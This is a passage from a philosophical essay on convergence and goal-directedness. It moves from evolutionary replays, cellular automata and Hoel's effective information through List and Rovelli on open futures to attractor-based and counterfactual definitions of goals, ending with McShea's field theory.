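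Something close to a replay of evolution has occasionally happened in nature. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species colonised it again and became flightless again. The biologist McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, treats this as a small case of a lineage reaching the same outcome twice. However, as with Lenski's flasks, both runs began with the same kind of organism, so they provide little evidence about what would have happened from a very different start.

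Part of the disagreement is about coarse-graining, or how broadly outcomes are grouped. Gould asked whether evolution would produce *humans* again, while Conway Morris points to the repeated appearance of broad types of solution, such as flight, vision and intelligence, so both could be right. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, suggest that if an environment allows only a few very good solutions, selection may produce them every time, but the order in which mutations arise, or a rare disturbance, can also lead a population to a different outcome.

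Lists of convergences are weaker evidence than they look because they usually leave out the lineages that could have arrived at a solution and didn't, like the eleven flasks without citrate users. The listed lineages also share a distant ancestry, and therefore a genetic code and much of their chemistry. The lists show that evolution often reaches similar results from different points within one history of life. Gould asked about a different history, and twelve flasks with constant food and no predators can't answer his question either.

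### Are evolutionary trends goal-directed?

"Evolution is not goal directed" is a standard warning to biology students, and McShea found it on many college course websites. Biologists spent much of the twentieth century separating their subject from ideas of progress and divine intention. Their case is strong because selection depends on which organisms reproduce under present conditions, and no mechanism lets a future benefit make a trait spread now.

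McShea accepts all of this but still concludes that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed would count as goal-directed to some degree. He uses the term roughly as it is used here, but adds that some larger outside structure guides the process. For the rails, that structure was the ecology of the island. For microbes more than two billion years ago, it was an atmosphere filling with oxygen, which favoured oxygen tolerance in most lineages, whatever they had been like before. He doesn't think any such trend was inevitable or intended.

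McShea counts trends with several kinds of cause as goal-directed. Selection may favour larger bodies at every size, for example. But average size can also rise without any general advantage to being large. If the first birds were about as small as a bird can be, their descendants could evolve to be larger but not smaller. McShea counts this trend too, provided that the lower limit is physical, such as the poor survival of extremely small birds. He doesn't count a trend whose limit is only mathematical, such as the fact that an animal can't have fewer than zero legs, or one that results from a run of unrelated causes, such as more food in one period and a colder climate in the next.

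The inclusion of limits is hard to reconcile with McShea's own criteria. A group of birds that started far above the minimum size would show no rise in average size until some of its lineages had shrunk to the limit. The trend therefore depends on where the group began, whereas a goal-directed process is supposed to reach its outcome from many starting points. His case is much stronger for oxygen tolerance, where one change in conditions pushed very different lineages in the same direction.

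Otherwise McShea and the textbooks disagree less than you would think from their slogans, since both deny that evolution has foresight or intentions. McShea also admits that on his account a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is slightly goal-directed, and that some readers will see this as a reason to reject it.

McShea's conclusion is also conditional, because biologists have documented only a few of the proposed trends, among them the increase in body size and the rise of organisms built from simpler organisms. Showing that such a trend would have survived a disturbance would require disturbing it, and there is only one history of life. Mass extinctions are the nearest substitute for that experiment. The number of species has recovered quickly after them, which looks like persistence, but McShea leaves open how many recoveries would be needed to rule out chance and how similar they would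 have to be.

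## How macrostates can allow several futures

In convergence, many pasts lead to one future. Choice seems to require the opposite, because someone who really chooses between tea and coffee should have both futures open from the same past. A deterministic law allows only one future for each microstate, but a macrostate contains many microstates, which can lead to different futures.

The position-and-memory system is an example. If the memory may hold any of its four values, a swap can take position 2 to 0, 1, 2 or 3. An observer who records only the position knows one past, but four futures are possible, even though the law for the pair is deterministic. After one swap, the observer has seen both numbers and can predict everything that follows. For the position to stay unpredictable, each swap must use a new memory whose value the observer cannot infer from the record.

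Walker wanted macrostates to have a causal role, not just unpredictable futures. The example illustrates her worry that deterministic laws leave them without one, because the memory alone determines the next position and the macrostate "position 2" contributes nothing. Her contest essay therefore ends with a model in which sets of states are themselves supposed to affect what happens.

### A ring of six cells

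The model is a cellular automaton, like the row of cells in Walker and Davies's argument about specially chosen laws. Of the 256 possible rules, Walker used rule 150, under which a cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values, modulo 2:

$$s_i' = s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1} \pmod 2 .$$

A cell is therefore on at the next step if one or all three of these cells are on now. A ring of six cells has 64 states.

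This law merges histories even at the finest level. Flipping the first, second, fourth and fifth cells of any state leaves the next state unchanged, because any three neighbouring cells include exactly two flipped ones and so every sum changes by an even number. Two other patterns of four flips have the same effect. Each reachable state therefore has four predecessors, so only 16 of the 64 states are reachable. After a second step only four remain, and these never change: 000000, 111111, 010101 and 101010. If all 64 starting states are equally likely, the entropy falls from 6 bits to 4 and then to 2. Since no coarse-graining is involved, the ring is a poor guide to how convergence arises under reversible laws.

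Walker then split the ring into two halves of three cells, A and B, each of which still follows rule 150. In the ordinary ring, updates to the end cells of A depend on the neighbouring cells of B. Walker instead divided B's states into two sets, each of which causes a different transformation of A, and did the same for A's effect on B. The transformation of A depends only on which set B's state belongs to.

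A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the end cells of A treat their missing neighbour as 1 if at least two of B's cells are on, and as 0 otherwise, and B's end cells treat A in the same way. (Walker's sets need not depend on the number of cells that are on.)

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 1 | 000 | 011 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 101 | 011 |
| 4 | 000 | 001 |

Someone who watches only A sees 000 followed once by 000 and once by 101. Someone who watches only B sees 011 followed first by 100 and later by 001. Each half can move from the same state to different next states, although the pair has only one future and repeats every four steps. From the same start (000001), the ordinary ring reaches 010101 after two steps and stays there.

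### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whose work on causation Walker had cited, asked about this model in a comment on Walker's essay. She had described it as black-boxing, which he understood as leaving some states out of a description, so her diagram should have had fewer states than the original. It had the same number. If she had added rules to represent causation from above, he wasn't sure what that showed, because any system may behave differently under new rules, and the new behaviour will have a microscopic description that includes those rules.

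Walker agreed that she had introduced a new "macro rule" and that her use of "black-boxing" was probably too loose. According to *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, strict coarse-graining depends only on the average of the parts, so 00, 01 and 10 might all count as "off". The paper uses black-boxing to mean classifying a group by its output. Walker's sets are part of the interaction between the halves, however an outsider describes them. She told Hoel that a fully microscopic account would be an automaton whose connections depend on its state. She also wanted the system's surroundings to obey the same microscopic laws as the system, so that the modeller couldn't feed in whatever input produced interesting behaviour.

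Hoel's objection seems right. B's three cells alone determine whether at least two of them are on, so we can rewrite the rule for A in terms of those cells without mentioning the set.

The branching doesn't depend on the macro rule either. In an ordinary ring, the two end cells of A read two different cells of B, so each state of A has four possible next states, compared with at most two when there are two sets. Walker suggested three cells inside an ordinary six-cell ring as a fairer comparison, and expected her version still to allow more possibilities. Her version allows fewer over one step, but it can allow more over longer runs because the ordinary ring soon stops changing. In both cases, A has several futures because we have left B out. List and Pivato (2019), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, suggest handling open systems this way, by treating outside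 disturbances as extra randomness.

Coupling through sets of states can still be a real feature of a system. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the air, so exchanging the speeds of two molecules makes no difference to it. This is due to how the thermostat is built and doesn't depend on what an onlooker knows about the molecules. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, argues that the components of many adaptive systems jointly produce large-scale properties and then adjust their behaviour to estimates of those properties. She proposes counting this as downward causation, the influence of a higher level of organisation on a lower one.

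But *How causal is "circular causality"?* separates two claims that the phrase can cover. The first is that one thing can affect the parts of another, as when a stone breaks a window and disrupts the molecular bonds in the glass. Hardly anyone finds that puzzling. The second, which is disputed, is that a whole acts on its own parts. In Walker's model, B acts on A, which is more like the stone breaking the window.

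Macrostates could have additional causal influence if the basic laws included them. In *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, Kent (2019) describes probabilistic automata in which higher-level structures influence events alongside the rule for individual cells. He thinks such models may be relevant to unifying quantum theory with classical physics. This approach would address Walker's worry by changing the laws, but she asked what macrostates could do under the deterministic laws we already have.

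### Effective information

Hoel's own theory is meant to show that a coarse description can capture stronger causation without any new rules. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes it as the first quantitative theory of emergence to combine Markov dynamics with a measure of causation based on intervention. In a Markov process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A system shows *causal emergence* if its present state influences the next one more strongly at the coarse level than at the fine level.

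The measure, *effective information*, comes from an imagined experiment. We set the system to each of its states equally often, see what follows, and ask how many bits the next state gives us about the state we set:

$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - \text{average } H(\text{next state, given the state we set}).$$

The first term is large when the outcomes vary widely. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains when we know what we set, so it is zero for a deterministic law.

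Hoel's example has four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three with probability 1/3 each, and from the fourth it always stays put. If we set the system to each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. The remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits after each of the first three states and zero after the fourth, an average of 1.189 bits. Subtracting this average from 2 bits gives an effective information of 0.811 bits.

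We group the first three states into one macrostate, "moving", and call the fourth "still". Each macrostate always leads to itself, and the effective information is 1 bit. The less detailed description captures more causation by this measure.

Noise lowers the score, and so does having several states lead to the same next state. Suppose the first three states all go to the first, while the fourth stays put. Nothing is random, but anyone who finds the system in the first state can't tell which of the three states we set it to.

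| Law | Entropy of next state | Remaining uncertainty | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states move at random, one stays | 2 bits | 1.189 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Three states go to one, one stays | 0.811 bits | 0 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Either law, with the three grouped | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four states, none of which merge | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Merging therefore counts as weak causation on Hoel's measure, although Samengo treats it as the mark of a goal. In the yeast network, the two measures add up to the initial entropy of 10 bits. If we set each of the 1,024 starting states equally often and record which attractor the model reaches, the effective information is 1.15 bits, the same as the final entropy. Samengo's measure, the fall in entropy, is the other 8.85 bits. A network that went to the same resting state from every start would score 10 bits on her measure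 and zero on Hoel's.

Merging does not guarantee that a coarser description will have more effective information. One step of the ordinary rule 150 ring has 4 bits of effective information out of a possible 6. Grouping its 64 states by which of the four fixed states they end in lowers this to 2 bits.

### Where the extra information comes from

Under a reversible deterministic law, nothing is random and no states merge. Effective information then has its maximum value, the logarithm of the number of states. Any grouping lowers it because fewer states remain. A complete description of an isolated system that obeys such a law can therefore never show causal emergence in this sense.

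*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* illustrates the theory with a gas, whose molecules behave randomly while exact equations relate its pressure and temperature. But in classical physics the collisions look random only to someone who isn't tracking every molecule. *Consilience in Causation* points out that the theory is relative to scale, so its "microscale" could be the individual connections in a brain rather than the most fundamental level of physics. It also finds causal emergence using other measures of causation, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. Even so, the noise that a coarser description removes may come from details that the chosen microscale already left out.

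A more damaging problem is that the coarse calculation changes how often we set each state. It sets "moving" and "still" equally often, which means setting the fourth state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. If we use those weights at the fine level, the next state has 1.792 bits of entropy and the remaining uncertainty is 0.792 bits. The information is therefore exactly 1 bit, the same as for the coarse description. Grouping can never increase the information when the weights stay the same, so the apparent gain of 0.189 bits comes entirely from changing them. A defender can reply that someone who controls only the macrostate has good reason to try both settings equally often. That seems fair as advice to an experimenter, but it doesn't show that the macrostate does anything beyond what its microstates do.

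Other critics deny that the measure concerns causation. *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) cites an argument to this effect by the philosopher Joe Dewhurst. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) raises the related objection that better predictions at the coarse level are not evidence of causal power there, because nobody can change a macrostate without also changing the microstate.

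Hoel revised the theory in 2025 in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The earlier version used only the scale with the most effective information. The revision calculates what each of many scales contributes beyond the finer ones, so it doesn't require choosing a single scale, which was awkward for something like an organism. But the calculation still starts from transition probabilities at a chosen finest scale, and if these describe a reversible deterministic law, there is no noise or merging of states for coarser scales to remove.

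### Branching histories without chance

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), the philosopher Christian List disputes the argument that free will requires the ability to do otherwise and that determinism rules out this ability. He accepts that, given the full physical state of the world, only one future is physically possible. But he thinks we should use our best theory of human behaviour to decide what a person *can* do, and that theory describes people and their surroundings much more coarsely. This lets him defend open futures without adding rules or measuring causal strength.

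To show that determinism can hold at one level and fail at another, he draws physical states as dots and physical histories as lines that run through them over five time steps and never branch. He then puts boxes around groups of dots, with each box standing for one state of the agent and the surroundings. Two lines may pass through the same boxes for a while and then enter different ones, so the history of boxes branches although every line is deterministic.

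List requires that the alternative itself be possible, given the same history of macrostates. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that a person can do otherwise if she *would* have done otherwise had she tried. That view is plainly compatible with determinism, but it implies that someone whose obsession prevents her from ever trying can still do otherwise.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues that List's own assumptions undermine his position, and offers a simple probabilistic model in which physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. The objection has intuitive force even without the model, because although two futures may be compatible with the macrostate, the agent is in one particular microstate, and only one future follows from it. In *Mechanical Choices* (2023), List considers the worry that alternative possibilities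 are at best a useful fiction. He answers that they are indispensable for explaining human behaviour, and that a system can be deterministic at a low level without being deterministic at every level.

List's alternatives don't depend on what anyone knows. The laws and the way microstates are grouped into macrostates determine which histories share the same macrostates, and measuring the exact microstate doesn't change that. The same was true of the marble's other possible starts. But the exact microstate determines which macrostate comes next, although the agent's current macrostate allows several.

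### What an open future costs

The physicist Carlo Rovelli accepts this consequence. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he says that to call something an agent is to ignore some of the physical links that explain what it does. A person pushing a piston can compress and heat a gas, and so can wind pushing air down a mountainside. To someone studying only the gas, the person and the wind are both agents, because their own causes don't matter to the study. A human being counts as an "independent agent" because the internal process is too complex for us to reconstruct.

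Rovelli describes $N$ possible histories of the macroscopic world that coincide until the agent acts and differ afterwards. This is consistent with determinism, since many microscopic histories fit each macroscopic one, and small differences between them can have large effects. He finds it harder to explain why the histories branch towards the future, when the microscopic laws treat both directions of time alike. He attributes this to low entropy in the past.

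He illustrates this with a very simple model. A warm object, the agent, occasionally touches a cooler world made of $N$ parts. The parts exchange heat quickly enough to reach the same temperature before each contact. At a contact, a small amount of heat $Q$ passes into one part, making it noticeably warmer than the rest for a short time. Nobody can tell beforehand from the macroscopic description which part it will be. Afterwards the description shows which of $N$ alternatives occurred, which is $\log_2 N$ bits of new information.

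Heat that flows from warm to cool raises the total entropy, and Rovelli argues that this rise must pay for the information. If the agent is at temperature $T_a$ and the world at $T_w$, the condition in bits is

$$\log_2 N < \frac{Q}{k \ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_a}\right).$$

At equal temperatures the right-hand side is zero, so no choice is possible. A body at 310 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin must give off more than about $8.9 \times 10^{-20}$ joules of heat to choose between two alternatives. This is 31 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature. But a resting person gives off around 100 joules every second, so the bound hardly restricts human choices.

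Rovelli justifies the bound by arguing that information has to come from somewhere, but this step is less secure than the rest. When the memory is random, the swap gives the position an unpredictable new value without raising the total entropy. But another swap would immediately undo the result, so a lasting effect may require entropy to increase. Either way, low entropy in the past seems necessary for choices as we know them, because a world at uniform temperature would have no living things to make them.

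As the model shows, branching requires little. A warm stone on a cold beach also passes heat to one patch of air and then another, in an order nobody can predict from a macroscopic description. By Rovelli's account, the stone selects among futures, even though it has no preferences and does not deliberate.

### Why we influence the future and not the past

Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, starts from a practical account of causes, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first can change the second, or at least its probability. Smoking and smoker's breath are both correlated with cancer, but only smoking counts as a cause, because quitting lowers the risk and treating the breath does not. The definition does not require the effect to come after the cause.

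Ismael argues that effects come after their causes because of the past hypothesis. Given that the universe began with low entropy, the present is full of records, such as footprints, scars and half-mixed cups of coffee. The present macrostate and the low-entropy beginning together fix every past event that left a macroscopic record. Once we hold both fixed, changing something now makes no difference to the probabilities of those events. No similar condition fixes the future, so an intervention can affect it.

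This asymmetry appears only in a macroscopic description, so one might suspect that it results from our blunt senses. Ismael replies that sharper senses would be of little use. To predict an open system from its microstate, we would also need to know about everything that might strike it from outside, down to individual air molecules and stray neutrons. Animals evolved to detect footprints and smells because such large-scale patterns are reliable. She compares agents to turbines in a hydroelectric dam, which turn the way the water flows because people built them to exploit the flow.

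Ismael gives the best reason so far to regard macroscopic causes as more than a convenience. A doctor who knew the position of every atom in a smoker would still want to know that quitting lowers the risk across nearly all the microstates a smoker might be in. But her argument doesn't show that the smoker's macrostate selects one of several futures.

### Laws that belong to the agent

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi claim more. They call a property of a system *supervenient* if it can't change unless the underlying parts change, as the average of a set of numbers can't change unless at least one number does. They then show why an ordinary property of this kind has no causal power of its own. Suppose the parts $x$ have a large-scale property $X = b(x)$, and their next state depends on both:

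$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t) = p(x_t, b(x_t)) .$$

The right-hand side depends on $x_t$ alone, so we can write the law without $X$. This is the mathematical form of Hoel's objection to Walker, where $x$ is the six cells and $X$ is the sets that the halves are in.

Their way out is to give the system a second law. They imagine a brain containing several neural networks, each acting as a mathematical function that turns one set of signals into another. A separate list of symbols, $c$, specifies an equation that these functions should satisfy, for instance that applying $X$ and then $Y$ gives the same result as applying $Y$ and then $X$. The brain measures how far the equation is from being true and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Meanwhile the list changes according to its own law:

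$$x_{t+1} = p(x_t, \text{error}(c_t, x_t)), \qquad c_{t+1} = P(c_t).$$

The list isn't a function of $x$, so the substitution no longer removes it. The full version also includes sensory inputs and other variables, and the two laws can run on different timescales. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law $P$ with the "I" that starts an action, and call the result agent determinism. They hold that agent determinism breaks no physical laws.

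As a working example, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi trained a network to turn one image of a coloured letter into another. Two functions each replaced part of the image's features, and half of the runs also penalised the network if the order of the two functions affected the result. The median discrepancy between the two orders was 0.000176 with the penalty and 0.056 without it. They present this as an error at the level of the whole changing the connections between the parts. But training a network to reduce an error normally does reduce it, and the researchers chose the equation themselves.

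The proposal depends on the list being independent of the parts, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi concede that changing the equation would require additional neural circuits outside the hierarchy of whole and parts. Those circuits are also made of atoms. If we include them in the microstate, the list becomes a function of that microstate, the two laws combine into one, and the substitution works again. The list is therefore related to the networks much as B was to A in Walker's automaton. Each can change the other's path, and we see several futures only while we leave one of them out. The mechanism may still explain well how a brain could change its own aims, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say they take no position on what downward causation ultimately is.

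### Does choice need several futures?

Rovelli's reply to defenders of top-down causation raises a problem for anyone who locates choice in branching, because the future branches only where the agent's reasons don't settle what happens. If an agent's values, memories and calculations are enough to account for what it does, as a chess program's rules account for its move, then the macroscopic description determines the action and there is only one future. If they are not enough, there may be several futures, but microscopic details determine which one occurs.

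Giving up determinism doesn't remove the difficulty. Potter and Mitchell (2022) object in *Naturalising Agent Causation* that quantum physics yields probabilities, so the present doesn't fix the future even at the lowest level. That would make the alternatives fully open. But if a random quantum event tips someone towards coffee, the choice is no more hers than if an unnoticed molecule had tipped her. Rovelli says that for his purposes quantum randomness can count as more detail left out of the description.

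So none of these proposals shows that a macrostate can by itself determine which of several futures occurs. In each, either the details left out of the description determine the outcome, as in List's boxes, or the model adds a new law. The existence of several possible futures is still a fact about the system and its laws, and in that limited sense it is not just a matter of ignorance.

The case for macroscopic causation is stronger and doesn't depend on branching. Potter and Mitchell also argue that an effect can depend on which macrostate a system is in and not on which microstate realises it. Suppose a woman in a café orders coffee because she is tired, and would have ordered tea if she had slept well. Her tiredness made a difference even if, being tired, she could only have ordered coffee. We are comparing two macrostates, tired and rested, and each may have a single future. If she would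 have ordered coffee in nearly every microstate compatible with being tired, many different starting states would lead to the same outcome, so her choice is also a case of convergence.

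## When convergence counts as pursuing a goal

The tired customer would have ordered coffee in nearly any of her possible microstates, and a marble released nearly anywhere in a bowl would come to rest at the bottom. Both are cases of convergence, but only the customer seems to want anything. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers and biologists tried to distinguish such cases by a system's behaviour and organisation, without mentioning wants or intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls their approach the system-property theory, a name he takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

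### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel and the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff looked for two signs of a goal. *Plasticity* means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means correcting for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon shows both, since it can fly to its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey does.

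The marble also shows persistence, because it still reaches the bottom if we flick it on the way. When a disturbance only moves a system to another state in the same basin of attraction, persistence follows from plasticity, because the new state is just another starting point. Persistence adds something to plasticity only when a disturbance lasts and changes the conditions the system works under.

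Suppose it is 5 °C outside, and a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. A heater that always gives off 1,500 watts will bring the room to 20 °C from any starting temperature, and back to 20 °C after somebody briefly opens the door. But if somebody leaves a window ajar, so that the room loses 125 watts per degree, it settles at 17 °C. A thermostat with a 2,000-watt heater keeps the room at about 20 °C in both cases, by running the heater 75% of the time with the window closed and 94% with it ajar. With the window wide open and a loss of 200 watts per degree, even the thermostat can't keep the room above 15 °C.

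The marble behaves like the plain heater. If we glue a strip of card across the slope, the marble stops behind it. Requiring a system to persist despite lasting changes therefore excludes the marble and keeps the thermostat, but only as a matter of degree, because every system fails if the change is large enough.

### Responses that could have been different

Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted a stricter criterion than convergence, because a pendulum also swings back to its lowest point however we push it. Each added that the response must be independent of the disturbance, though they defined independence differently. Roughly, the disturbance alone must not determine the response through physical law.

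Sommerhoff compared a chicken pecking at a grain with a fake chicken that always pecks in the middle, whether the grain is on the left, in the middle or on the right. When the grain is in the middle, both birds hit it, so we have to move the grain to tell them apart. The laws of physics would also allow a chicken that always pecked to the left of the grain, so the match between beak and grain comes from something about the chicken. In the marble's case, gravity and the slope fix the force that pulls it back, so it couldn't have responded differently.

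But this comparison treats the two cases unequally. If the chicken's nervous system obeys deterministic laws, then its present state and the position of the grain also determine where it pecks. The chicken could have responded differently only if its nerves had been different, but the marble would also have responded differently on an upside-down bowl. The independence condition excludes the marble only if we hold the bowl fixed and let the nerves vary. There is some reason to treat them differently, since a small change inside the chicken would alter its response even if its surroundings stayed the same, but the condition as stated doesn't include that reason.

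### Attractors far from equilibrium

The marble at the bottom of the bowl is in equilibrium and stays there without any supply of energy. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* describes a pendulum coming to rest in the same way and treats thermodynamic equilibrium in general as an attractor that different causes lead to. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen excludes such cases by defining a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium. A living body is an example, because it has to keep using energy to stay as it is. Heylighen argues that this definition accounts for plasticity, persistence and the other features that earlier writers listed, including negative feedback, in which a system responds to a deviation by reducing it.

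The definition still includes a plain heater. A room heated to 20 °C on a cold day is far from equilibrium with the air outside, and it reaches 20 °C from any starting temperature. A candle flame also qualifies, since it recovers its shape after a draught. The philosopher García-Valdecasas (2021) makes a similar objection to theories that explain the purposes of organisms by self-production. Autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up that reaction, meets the conditions of those theories without having a purpose.

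Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, also find autocatalysis insufficient, because sets of such reactions tend to be unstable and too dependent on their surroundings. They start from networks of reactions that maintain themselves, and add negative feedback and a reference level, the value that the feedback restores. This would exclude the plain heater, which has no feedback from the room's temperature, and presumably the thermostat, which doesn't maintain itself. Yet *A Research Story*, from CLEA, the Brussels research centre where Busseniers and Heylighen work, counts thermostats among goal-directed systems.

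Heylighen's condition also excludes some outcomes that people plainly pursue. A ball lying in the net and a finished wall are both at equilibrium. Only the footballers and bricklayers working towards these outcomes have to stay far from equilibrium.

### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint wanted a definition of optimization that would cover computer programs, trees and people building a house, partly for use in discussions of AI. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large basin of attraction to a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition applies to the whole system, so a building site includes the builders as well as the bricks.

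One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting an estimate $x$:

$$x \to x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2-2).$$

If someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, the program still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. All positive numbers up to 15 lead to the right answer, but the basin doesn't include every number the computer can store, as Flint claims. From −1 the estimate goes to −1.414, and from anything above about 22.4 each correction overshoots so far that the estimates grow without limit.

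Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because although they always come to rest, nudging one on the way changes their final arrangement. A satellite is not one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system withstand many more disturbances, although a tiny fault in the robot's memory could now ruin it.

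Flint also asks whether a very small change to a system would give it a different target. Changing a few digits in the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but without the robot, the ball will end up somewhere new only if we reshape the valley. This supplies the reason missing from the condition of independence. A chicken's response could have been different in the sense that a small change inside the chicken would change it.

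A large planet that pulls in smaller ones also meets the definition. Flint accepts this and grants that the definition doesn't yet capture agency. *Defining optimization* lists simple attractors as a difficult case for most definitions of this kind, because people who study optimization are usually interested in surprising or impressive outcomes. Comparing the sizes of the basin and the target doesn't help much to separate simple attractors from systems that pursue goals. A program that only sets a 64-digit binary number to zero takes $2^{64}$ starting states to one, and with a 1,000-digit number it takes $2^{1000}$ to one. By Samengo's measure, the entropy falls by 64 bits in the first case and 1,000 in the second, but neither program seems to be pursuing a goal.

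### Do rising entropy and death qualify?

Everything in a sealed box eventually decays towards maximum entropy, from almost any start and despite almost any disturbance. Flint says this does not make the universe an optimizing system, except perhaps an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin of states that lead to it.

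This answer works only if we count microstates, and then it excludes too much. As with the gas and the marble, reversible laws can't map the starting microstates of an isolated system into a smaller set, so no isolated system could have a target smaller than its basin. For example, fungal spores in a sealed box of soil and air grow into mushrooms. The mushrooms look like a special outcome, but the entropy of the box has risen, so "mushrooms and slightly warmer air" contains more microstates than the soil and spores did.

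If we count macrostates instead, the mushrooms qualify, but so does a metal bar whose temperature evens out. The bar could have started with any of a huge number of temperature patterns, all of which lead to the uniform one.

Flint suggests that we could assume an outside source of power. A growing tree would then count as pursuing a goal, since it takes in sunlight and gets rid of entropy as heat, but the mushrooms in their sealed box still would not. Water in a freezer would also count, because its entropy falls. No single way of counting includes all the growing things and excludes all the settling ones.

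Death raises the same difficulty. An animal can die from almost any state and never comes back, so death is about the most reliable outcome in biology, although nobody would call it the animal's goal. Flint's size condition seems to exclude an animal's death, because atoms can form a dead body in vastly more ways than a living one, but it does not exclude death when death is a single state. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours, so any board whose live cells are scattered far apart becomes empty at the next step. The empty board counts as a target under Flint's definition because a great many starting boards lead to it.

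### Goals that a system never reaches

All these conditions describe systems that usually succeed. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories and complained that they leave out behaviour directed at goals that nobody ever reaches.

Suppose a missile is 10 metres to the left of its proper course and corrects by two and a half times its error. It ends up 15 metres to the right, then 22.5 metres to the left, and keeps getting further off course, so it never hits the target. We would still say that it was aimed at the target, because every correction is in the right direction, only too large. We can't say this on an account based on attractors, since the target isn't an attractor for such a missile. On that account, we also can't say that the yeast model fails when a switched-off protein leaves it stuck outside its main resting state, because the state it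 is stuck in is an attractor too.

A system's goal is even harder to identify when there are no corrections to observe. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when no mouse comes out. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it fits the goal of catching a bird equally well.

The obvious answer uses a counterfactual. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have pursued and caught it. Tugby shows that this runs into the same trouble as attempts to define dispositions, such as being fragile, by what would happen in other circumstances:

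- *The goal may disappear when we test for it.* Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it was waiting for one. We can stipulate that the cat keeps the same psychological state throughout, as the philosopher David Lewis proposed for dispositions.
- *Something outside may get in the way.* Lewis's repair doesn't help a bird of prey that keeps missing because its victims cast confusing shadows. The bird hasn't changed, and it still would not have caught anything.
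- *The test may find goals that aren't there.* If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone after that, but it wasn't crouching at a mousehole in order to get cream.

Adding "provided that there are no obstacles" to the definition doesn't help, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the definition becomes trivial, since any failure by the cat would count as the result of an obstacle.

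One of the more promising repairs that Tugby mentions, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, is to check whether an object would respond in a suitable *proportion* of cases. For goals, this proportion is close to the share of starting states in a basin of attraction. The repair handles the salmon example well, because mice rarely appear at the same time as salmon, but the proportion depends on how we weight the cases, as it did for the yeast.

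Ruling out cream as the cat's goal takes a different test. These counterfactuals are all about what the cat would do next, but we can also ask what would have kept it from crouching there at all. Without the smell of mice, the cat would have gone elsewhere, but it would have crouched there whether or not there was cream in the kitchen. Counterfactual pasts can thus narrow down a goal that counterfactual futures leave open, though one could surely construct a counterexample with an interfering owner for this test too.

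Tugby suggests that we stop trying to define goals by counterfactuals. He explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some complex systems, a power to bring about an outcome in a plastic and persistent way. A system can have this power without ever succeeding, just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. The counterfactuals are then symptoms of the power. This account allows for failure, but it doesn't help us find out which power the cat has, since we would still have to infer it from the symptoms. Tugby also doubts that the account covers goals that are impossible to achieve.

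### Guidance from an enclosing field

McShea, who argued that many evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree, looks for the source of goals outside the system. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) develops this idea as field theory, where a field is any large physical structure that surrounds an entity and can affect it wherever it goes. For example, a sea turtle follows the Earth's magnetic field to the beach where it hatched. The field can guide the turtle there from wherever it starts (plasticity) and bring it back on course however far it drifts (persistence). Field theory therefore explains these two usual signs of goal-directedness as results of guidance by a field.

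The turtle's brain matters too, but Babcock and McShea think it couldn't guide the turtle without the field. They cite an experiment on dung beetles, which roll dung balls away from the heap in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal them. When researchers fitted the beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, the beetles lost their way. They had been steering by the Milky Way, and nobody could have discovered this by studying only their nerves and muscles.

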